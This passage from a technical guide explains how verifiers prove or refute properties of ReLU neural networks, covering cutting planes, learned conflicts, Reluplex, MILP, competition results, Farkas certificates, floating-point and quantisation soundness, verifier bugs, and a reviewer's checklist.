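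The triangle relaxation describes each unit separately. In 2019, Salman and colleagues argued in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limits what such methods can prove. Even the best relaxation of this kind, solved to optimality, left a considerable gap between the robustness it could prove and the robustness attacks could refute. The same limit appears in the example, where no relaxation that treats the two units separately gives a bound below 3 when l = −2 and u = 2.

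One constraint on both units together closes the gap:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

The constraint holds in all four triangles of the square. In the right triangle, for example, it reduces to 2·x1 ≤ x1 + 1, which is true because x1 is at most 1. With this constraint, y is at most 2, and the verifier needs no split. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane because it cuts false behaviours off the relaxation but keeps every true one.

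Finding useful cutting planes is the difficult part, because a large network has too many groups of units to examine them all. MILP solvers have long generated cutting planes from the 0/1 variables. GCP-CROWN (2022) includes cutting planes in the backward pass, and BICCOS (2024) derives new ones from cases that branch and bound has already closed. α,β-CROWN uses both methods. The 2019 result still holds for single-unit relaxations, but the leading verifiers no longer rely only on these. The competition scores whole tools, so its results do not show how much the cutting planes contribute.

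### Learned conflicts

When a case closes, no violating input can have that combination of on/off states, and the solver can record the combination as a conflict. In the example, the case z1 ≤ 0 gives the conflict "unit 1 off", so every violating input must have unit 1 on. In a larger network, a conflict might be "unit 4 on and unit 9 off". The solver then skips every pattern that contains both states, a quarter of the total. It can also write the conflict as a cutting plane, d4 + (1 − d9) ≤ 1.

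Short conflicts exclude more patterns than long ones, so when the linear constraints for a case have no solution, Ehlers's solver looks for a small subset that is contradictory on its own. Only the units in that subset enter the conflict. The solver combines a satisfiability solver, which chooses the states and manages the conflicts, with a linear programming solver, which checks the relaxation before each new split. NeuralSAT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, combines conflict learning with more recent bounding methods.

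*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries conflicts over from one query to the next. A conflict stays valid if the new query is about the same network and its input region and set of unsafe outputs both lie inside those of the old query. So the conflict "unit 1 off", found when checking y ≤ 2.5, is also valid for y ≤ 2.7, because every output above 2.7 is also above 2.5. It is not valid for y ≤ 1.5, because at the input (0.8, −0.9) unit 1 is off and y is 1.7.

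A binary search for a robustness radius produces many related queries. Suppose the solver finds a counterexample at radius 0.5, then proves robustness at 0.25, and next tries 0.375. The query at 0.375 can reuse the conflicts from 0.5, because the region at 0.5 contains the region at 0.375, but it can't reuse those from 0.25. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on radius searches, on input splitting and on finding minimal sets of input features that explain a decision. It made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, so the result doesn't show how much the method would speed up the fastest tools.

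### Reluplex

*Reluplex* extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method starts with values that satisfy all the equations but may break some limits on individual variables, and it repairs one broken limit at a time. In each equation, one variable depends on the others. To change a dependent variable directly, the algorithm first pivots, rearranging the equation so that another variable becomes the dependent one.

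The 2017 algorithm also lets h differ from ReLU(z) for a while and repairs such pairs in the same way. Take a search for an output of at least 1.6, which would refute y ≤ 1.5. All variables start at 0:

| Repair | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too low |
| Raise y by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | First unit |
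| Raise z1 by raising x1 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | x1 is too high, second unit |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | Second unit |
| Raise h2, which lowers h1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | First unit |
| Raise h1, which raises y | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | Nothing |

The last row is a counterexample, which the solver found without splitting on a unit. If a variable breaks its limit and no other variable can move to correct it, the current constraints have no solution. The solver then returns to its latest split and tries the other state. If it has no splits to return to, it reports that the property holds. Repairs can also undo each other endlessly, so the solver splits on a unit when repairing it fails repeatedly.

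When *Reluplex* was published, other dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* proved properties of the much larger ACAS Xu networks, though some runs never finished. Most of today's leading tools instead compute bounds over whole layers, because this suits GPUs better than making repairs one at a time.

### MILP solvers

An MILP solver first solves the 0/1 encoding from the section on building the constraint system with fractional values of d allowed. Eliminating d from a unit's four inequalities gives exactly Ehlers's triangle, so the first bound for the example is again 3. The solver then runs branch and bound on the 0/1 variables and adds cutting planes.

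Commercial MILP solvers do all this without code specific to neural networks, which makes them convenient for small networks. However, solving a linear program for every case takes too long on large networks. α,β-CROWN uses an MILP solver only for smaller networks, and supplies it with bounds from α-CROWN.

### Computing the exact set of outputs

The methods so far answer one query at a time. In 2017, Xiang and colleagues instead computed the set of all values a layer can produce and passed that set on to the next layer. A weighted sum maps a polyhedron to a polyhedron. An unstable ReLU unit splits the polyhedron in two. The part with z ≥ 0 stays as it is, and the part with z ≤ 0 collapses onto h = 0.

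In the example, the weighted sums turn the input square into a diamond in the (z1, z2) plane with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two ReLU units then act one after the other:

1. The first unit keeps the right half of the diamond and flattens the left half onto the vertical axis, between −2 and 2.
2. The second unit keeps everything above the horizontal axis and flattens the rest onto it.

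The result is four sets, one for each activation pattern: a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), two line segments on the triangle's edges, and a single point at one of its corners. On the triangle, h1 + h2 ranges from 0 to 2, which is the exact range of y.

The verifiers nnenum and NNV store such polyhedra as star sets, which also record the inputs that lead to each output. NNV can therefore return the complete set of counterexamples. For y ≤ 1.5, that set consists of three pieces along the right edge of the square. This set is more informative than a single point for an engineer who wants to restrict a controller's operating range or collect new training data. However, the number of polyhedra can double at every unstable unit, so both tools try approximate sets first.

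### Choosing a method

| Query | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| The network has only a few inputs and the property probably has a margin | Linear bounds with splits on inputs |
| The threshold may be exactly the true maximum | Splits on units, or MILP |
| The network is small and an MILP solver is at hand | MILP with tight bounds on every unit |
| The network classifies images | Linear bounds on a GPU with splits on units |
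| Many queries concern the same network and become narrower | Conflict learning with reuse |
| The engineer needs the whole output range or all counterexamples | Exact output sets |

Every row starts with an attack because it runs quickly and, if it finds a counterexample, no further work is needed. The table is only a rough guide, because a tool with modest overall results can do very well on a particular network. For instance, nnenum came eleventh in the 2026 competition but solved every query about the component-lifetime and aircraft-taxiing networks.

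### What verifiers solve today

The 2026 competition is the best recent source of comparable measurements. Its organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, with 24 problem sets and 3,373 queries in the main track. In the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 problem sets. Six of the 2026 entrants show how the methods compare:

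| Tool | Main methods | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds, unit splits, cutting planes, MILP | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, splits on a GPU | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splits on inputs or units | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds, learned conflicts | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
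| NNV | Star sets | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | PGD, then linear bounds without splits | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

The last row gives a rough idea of how many queries the first three steps can settle. SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so the later methods matter mainly for proofs. These figures probably understate what simple bounds can do on everyday queries, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the proposers of several image problem sets had removed the queries that plain CROWN could already prove.

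The totals also depend on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a set of small text classifiers, and the two leading tools solved all of those queries. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94 to 91 per cent. Two developers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

On ACAS Xu, three tools solved every query within the time limit. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 queries. NNV took 19 to 98 seconds on each of 44 of them and did not solve the other. The progress since 2017 comes partly from faster hardware, so these times do not measure the algorithms alone.

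In the extended track, α,β-CROWN also settled all 50 queries that compare two ACAS Xu networks, under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. It proved 46 and refuted four.

The SAT ReLU problem set uses the 3-SAT construction from the hardness proof, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four tools solved all 100 queries, but nnenum proved only three of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. A verifier's search strategy therefore matters on problems with little geometric structure.

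### Network size

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Other problem sets show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by best tool | Solved by third-best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 | 9 of 80 |
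| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 137 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The drone network is the smallest in the table, yet only two of the 13 tools proved any of its properties. These properties cover a large region of states and need tight bounds. The VGG-16 properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. If the region is small enough, most units are stable even in a network of this size. The VGG-16 result therefore shows that verifiers can process such a large network, but does not show that they can prove useful robustness for it on arbitrary images.

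The problem set ReluSplitter tests the role of unstable units directly. Its generator takes an existing query and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. The set contains 120 queries, including the original versions. The two leading tools solved all of them, but PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

Layers other than ReLUs create further difficulties. On small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so no competition result contradicts ACT's claim, but a lead this large needs an independent check. For traffic-sign networks whose layers round their values to 1 or −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

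### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Besides lowering the error on the training examples, certified training computes bounds over a small region around each example and lowers the worst error these bounds allow. Interval bounds add little computation. The resulting networks tend to have fewer unstable units and tighter bounds, but they classify fewer images correctly. A newer method, MTL-IBP, combines the error from interval bounds with the error an attack achieves, so developers can trade accuracy against provability.

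These networks are still not easy to verify. The competition report describes running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time in total. The competition's problem set for these networks contained 60 properties, deliberately including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

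The timeouts also make it hard to compare the networks. The section on writing properties gave the accuracy and proved share of one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255. The timeouts and a wider version of the same network put those figures in context:

| Network | Correct on test images | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

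The wide network may be more robust than the standard one despite its lower proved share, because the property may hold in the cases where the verifier timed out. If it held in all of them, the share of images that are correct and robust would be 72.6 per cent for the standard network and 74.6 per cent for the wide one. A developer who picks the network with the higher proved share would be choosing partly by how well the verifier handles it. The comparison is more reliable at radius 8/255, where only about 1.3 per cent of attempts timed out for either network. The proved shares at that radius differ by less than one percentage point.

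## Checking the verdict

A verifier either reports a violation, reports that the property holds, or stops without an answer. Each outcome requires a different check.

### "Violated": replay the counterexample

A violation comes with an input that anyone can try. Replaying it takes three steps:

1. Check that the input satisfies every constraint of the region.
2. Run the deployed network on it, with the real preprocessing.
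3. Check that the output breaks the requirement as originally written, since the solver worked with a negated version.

Suppose a solver returns the input (0.8, 0.1) as a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 for the example network. Both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and the network outputs 1.6, so the property is false. If the property compares two runs, the reviewer has to run the network on both inputs and check that the inputs are related as the property requires.

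Some replays fail because solvers allow constraints to be violated by a small tolerance. A solver might return (1.0000001, 0), which lies outside the square. Moving the input to the nearest permitted point often gives a valid counterexample, and here (1, 0) still gives y = 2. The deployed system may also receive only some of the inputs the query allows. For example, a camera with 256 grey levels never produces a pixel value of 0.5013, and the violation may disappear once we round the value to one of the camera's grey levels.

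A failed replay shows only that this one input does not violate the property. Other inputs still might, so the query counts as undecided until another run resolves it.

### "Timeout": what a partial result still proves

A timeout doesn't settle whether the property holds, but the run may still have proved a weaker bound. Suppose a verifier checks y ≤ 2.5 and stops after the triangle relaxation, which gives y ≤ 3, while its attack has found an input that gives y = 2. The true maximum then lies between 2 and 3. An engineer who can accept a limit of 3 doesn't need to run the verifier again.

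If the verifier has already split the query, the bound for the whole region is the largest bound among all cases, open and closed. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) formalizes this as a rule for merging the bounds from the branches of a split into one bound for the undivided case.

Closed cases also prove the property on part of the region. Once the case z1 ≤ 0 is closed, y ≤ 2.5 holds wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which is half of the square. Splits on inputs give more useful partial results than splits on units, because an operator can restrict a machine to a box of inputs but cannot easily restrict it to the inputs that switch off a particular unit. The share of closed cases is little evidence of whether the property is true, since a single open case could contain a counterexample.

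An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" before reaching its time limit. More time will not help in that case, and the query requires a different method.

### "Holds": Farkas's lemma

A verdict of "holds" is correct only if the search missed no counterexample, which no single run of the network can confirm. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving a verifier correct is usually infeasible because verifiers are complex programs tuned for speed. Instead, the verifier can write out a certificate for a much smaller program to check. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can make the checker reject a certificate but not accept a false claim.

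The certificates use Farkas's lemma. It concerns a list of linear inequalities, each with a weighted sum of variables on the left and a constant on the right, joined by ≤. The list has no solution exactly when we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them so that every variable cancels and the result is 0 ≤ c for some negative c. In matrix notation, A·v ≤ b has no solution exactly when some λ satisfies

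λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

If such multipliers exist, the list has no solution, because any solution would also satisfy the sum, 0 ≤ c, which is false. Conversely, every unsolvable list has such multipliers, and they can be rational if the coefficients are rational.

Take the property y ≤ 2.5 and the case in which both units are on, so that y = 2·x1. A violation needs 2·x1 ≥ 2.5, which we write as −2·x1 ≤ −2.5. Adding twice the inequality x1 ≤ 1 gives

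```
-2·x1         ≤ -2.5
 2·x1         ≤  2
---------------------
 0            ≤ -0.5
```

The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole certificate for this case. A solver works with all the variables, so its certificate is longer (an equation may have a multiplier of either sign):

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| −y ≤ −2.5 (violation) | 1 |
| y − h1 − h2 = 0 | 1 |
| h1 − z1 = 0 (first unit on) | 1 |
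| h2 − z2 = 0 (second unit on) | 1 |
| z1 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 1 |
| z2 − x1 + x2 = 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 2 |

Everything on the left cancels, and the right side again adds up to −0.5.

For the property y ≤ 2, the violation is y > 2, so the same multipliers give 0 < 0. A checker that tracks strict inequalities can accept this as a contradiction, but one that doesn't gets only 0 ≤ 0, which is always true. Another option is an entailment certificate, whose multipliers combine the known inequalities into the desired bound instead of a contradiction. With both units on, doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, which is y ≤ 2. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses both entailment and Farkas certificates.

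Entailment certificates are also useful when a verification run times out, because they can still prove a weaker bound. For example, adding h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1, h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1 and x1 ≤ 1 proves y ≤ 3. The checker would reject the multipliers used in this sum as a proof of y ≤ 2.5 but accept them as a proof of y ≤ 3.

### The proof tree

A verifier that splits a query needs a certificate for every case it closes. The cases form a tree, with the original query at the root, a split at each branching point and a contradiction at each leaf. The three-case proof of y ≤ 2.5 from the previous section has these leaves:

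| Leaf | What the case gives | Bounds to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 | 0.5 times x1 ≤ 1, 0.5 times −x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The checker has four things to confirm:

1. The constraints describe the right network and property. The checker should read the original files itself instead of trusting the verifier's copy.
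2. The cases at every split cover everything. The pair z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0 does, but z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0.1 would leave a gap.
3. Every leaf has a valid certificate that uses only constraints that apply in that leaf.
4. Every bound that the verifier derived along the way has its own proof. The first leaf uses h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1, which is valid only because z2 lies between −2 and 2.

Skipping the second check can mean accepting a false property. For example, if x2 is restricted to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, the claim that y ≤ 1.5 is false, because (1, 0) gives 2. Yet y is at most 0.4 whenever at least one unit is off, so every case except "both on" has a valid certificate. A tree that omits that case would contain only correct arithmetic but would not prove the claim.

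Solvers compute multipliers in rounded arithmetic and may return 1.9999999 instead of 2. Gokavarapu's checker requires exact cancellation, so someone first has to convert the multipliers into suitable fractions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the form of the lemma used by the verifier Marabou, which tolerates small errors. Its certificate has one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and computes the largest value that the variables' bounds allow for the left side. In the example, the equations combine to 2·x1 − y = 0, but x1 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5 keep the left side at or below −0.5, so it cannot equal 0. A slightly wrong multiplier leaves behind a tiny multiple of some variable, but that variable also has bounds, so the maximum changes only slightly and stays below 0.

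### How large certificates get

The certificate for one leaf can be short. Gokavarapu proves that an unsolvable system in d variables has a Farkas certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many inequalities it contains. An ACAS Xu network with 610 variables therefore needs at most 611 non-zero multipliers per leaf, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially. The paper reports no experiments.

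Isac and colleagues measured complete proofs. During its search, Marabou stores every bound it learns in case a later step uses it, so its proofs contain many bounds that no contradiction depends on. The new method works backwards from each contradiction and keeps only the learned bounds that contribute to it. It then drops any of these that are not necessary for the contradiction. Suppose that in the first leaf Marabou had replaced an original bound h2 ≤ 2.4 by h2 ≤ 2. The original bound already gives 0 ≤ −0.1, so the learned bound can be dropped.

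The table gives averages before and after minimisation for the queries that every compared version solved. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists in a proof.

| Queries | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 s → 3 s | 87 s → 93 s |
| Digit classifier (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |
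| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 6 s → 1 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |

Before minimisation, checking a proof for the digit classifier took longer than finding it. On ACAS Xu, memory was the tighter limit. With 16 GB, the original version solved 123 of 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Removing unused bounds eliminated the memory failures and raised the number solved to 151, with a limit of five hours per query. The fastest competition tools take less than two minutes per query on a similar set, but the competition does not require certificates. A reviewer who insists on certificates must therefore accept smaller networks or longer runs.

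One ACAS Xu query shows why the check is worth doing. Marabou reported that the property held, but in some runs its proof failed certification. Isac and colleagues suspect that numerical instability caused the failures.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou, so the same mistake could affect both. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a separate checker for Marabou's proofs. It is the first checker for neural network verification with a formal proof of its correctness.

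Only a few verifiers produce certificates. Many of the fast ones gain their speed by replacing the network with a simpler one that allows all of the original's behaviours and possibly others. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing proof-producing tools do not support this step. The paper proposes a proof in two parts, one showing that the simpler network is safe and the other that it allows all of the original's behaviours.

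With other tools, a reviewer can request whatever evidence the method produces. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four kinds: a dual solution of a relaxation (multipliers, as above), a finite set of pieces that cover the region, with a bound for each, a proof that no activation pattern permits a violation, and a set that contains all reachable outputs. For a tool of the CROWN family, a list of the cases with the slopes and multipliers used in each would be enough. A small program can recompute the bounds from this list in exact arithmetic without repeating the search for good slopes.

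### Real numbers and machine numbers

A correct certificate proves a statement about the network as a function on real numbers. But computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation.

Imagine a machine that keeps two decimal digits. Let x1 be at most 0.97 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, so that the example network's output never exceeds 1.94 and the property y ≤ 1.95 is true. At the input (0.97, 0.09) the machine computes:

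- z1 = 1.06, which it rounds to 1.1
- z2 = 0.88
- y = 1.1 + 0.88 = 1.98, which it rounds to 2.0

The machine's output violates a property that the network satisfies in exact arithmetic. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven decimal digits, so a single rounding error is very small, but a large network performs millions of operations and the errors can add up.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 needs one more bit than the format can hold, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The result also depends on precision, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.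 *TAO* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including compilers that merge operations and schedulers that vary from run to run. One network can therefore give different outputs for the same input.

Even simple properties can fail this way. The activation function softsign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit implementation sometimes does. A proof in exact arithmetic that a network with softsign units is monotonic would therefore not carry over to the program.

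### Proved networks that failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs on which networks changed their decision even though a verifier had proved the networks robust there. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues instead exploited rounding errors inside the verifier, and built networks for which its MILP solver gave wrong results.

Szász and colleagues constructed networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of operations. One classified 98 per cent of test digits correctly in one precision and almost none in the other. They ran eight verifiers on such networks, in ten configurations including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, and every configuration certified some of the networks as robust although the harmful behaviour was possible in deployment. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-number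 network and practically sound if they hold for the deployed program, and they found that none of the tested tools was practically sound.

These networks were built to deceive, so the result does not show how often an honestly trained network that has been proved safe fails in use. The result matters most when the reviewer has no reason to trust the network's supplier. For other networks, the main danger is a property that holds by only a very small margin.

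There are three common replies, and they solve different problems.

Exact rational arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding errors. Checking the certificates with fractions would have exposed the false proofs that Zombori and colleagues obtained. As Szász and colleagues stress, exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network, because the proof still describes the network as computed in real numbers.

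A **safety margin** can account for rounding error in the deployed network. If the machine's output differs from the exact output by at most E, then proving y ≤ t − E for the exact network guarantees y ≤ t on the machine. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, rounding gives each operation a relative error of at most about 2^−24. For the example network this makes E less than one millionth, so a proof of y ≤ 2.499999 guarantees y ≤ 2.5 on the machine for inputs that it can store exactly. A classifier needs a margin of 2E between the scores, because each score can be off by up to E.

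Margins can also handle an unknown summation order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, but a cautious bound doesn't require finding that order. In any order, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 this is about 4, so the true value of 1 could appear as anything from −3 to 5. The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that the result is unreliable. In deep networks E can grow so large that no useful property can be proved. *TAO* uses tighter, measured error limits alongside guaranteed ones, but the measured limits are statistical and cannot support a proof.

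Modelling the machine's arithmetic gives the strongest guarantee. If the deployed program always uses the same order of operations, interval bounds computed in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, contain its output. However, forcing a fixed order slows the program down. A general software verifier can also check the network's code, but such tools do not scale well to large networks.

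### Quantised networks

Many devices store weights and intermediate values with only a few bits. This quantisation can change a network far more than 32-bit rounding does. In fixed-point arithmetic with 4 bits, two of them after the binary point, the available numbers run from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. A weight of 0.9 becomes 1. The example network's maximum output, 2, does not fit, so the device either cuts it to 1.75 or wraps it around to −2. If it wraps around, even the property y ≥ 0 fails. A proof about the network before quantisation therefore does not carry over to the device unless a further proof bounds the difference.

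*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. It proved the problem PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this conclusion is too broad. Their classification of the search for a violation depends on the type of property and on whether the arithmetic is fixed beforehand:

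| Network | Linear constraints | Constraints on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational, to be run in a given fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational, to be run in a given floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational, to be run in any given floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class open |

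For a network that is already quantised, membership in NP is simple to prove. Every input has a fixed number of bits, so the input itself is a short witness, and running the network once confirms it. The problem stays NP-hard because the 3-SAT construction needs only weights such as 0, 1 and 0.5, which even crude formats can store. PSPACE becomes relevant when the query gives the number of bits as an ordinary number, because a ten-digit number can specify billions of bits, and a counterexample may then be exponentially longer than the query.

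Quantisation thus leaves the complexity class unchanged for linear properties. Alsmann and colleagues infer that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. Their proof for number formats given in the query assumes that converting the network takes polynomial time, which is not a problem for the 8 or 16 bits used in real hardware. Running times can still differ within the same complexity class. Once a network rounds its intermediate values, fixing the activation pattern no longer makes it linear, so the solver can no longer use the linear programs that make the real-valued case manageable. In 2020, verifiers could handle much larger real-valued networks than quantised ones.

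### Bugs in verifiers

Some wrong verdicts come from ordinary programming mistakes. They are hard to notice, because for most difficult queries nobody knows the right answer.

*SoundnessBench* (2024), the source of the competition's problem set with hidden counterexamples, avoids this problem. Its designers trained 26 networks to fail at 206 chosen inputs and behave robustly almost everywhere else, so a verifier is wrong if it reports "holds" for a property that covers one of those inputs. The test exposed bugs in three established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed SoundnessBench for the annual competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicated a bug.

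Passing such a test is limited evidence that a tool is correct. A tool that always answers "unknown" never gives a wrong verdict, and the test would miss a bug in how the tool handles layer types the test doesn't include. Certificates are better evidence because they apply to the specific verdict being checked.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Network.** Does the verified file match the deployed one, including preprocessing and quantisation? Comparing checksums takes seconds.
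2. **Query.** Does it express the requirement in the right units, and does its region contain at least one input?
3. **Tally.** How many queries ended in "holds", "violated" and "timeout"? Count timeouts and failed replays as unproved.
4. **Counterexamples.** Has someone replayed each one on the deployed system?
5. **Certificates.** Did an independent checker accept each proof in exact arithmetic, and did it confirm that the cases cover the whole region?
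6. **No certificate.** Which version of the verifier produced the verdict, does a tool with a different method agree, and how does the verifier perform on planted counterexamples?
7. **Arithmetic.** Is the proved margin larger than a guaranteed bound on the rounding error, for every order of operations the hardware may use?
8. **Changes.** Has anyone retrained, compressed or recompiled the network, or moved it to other hardware, since the proof? Retraining or compression calls for a new proof, while new software or hardware calls for a new look at the rounding margin.
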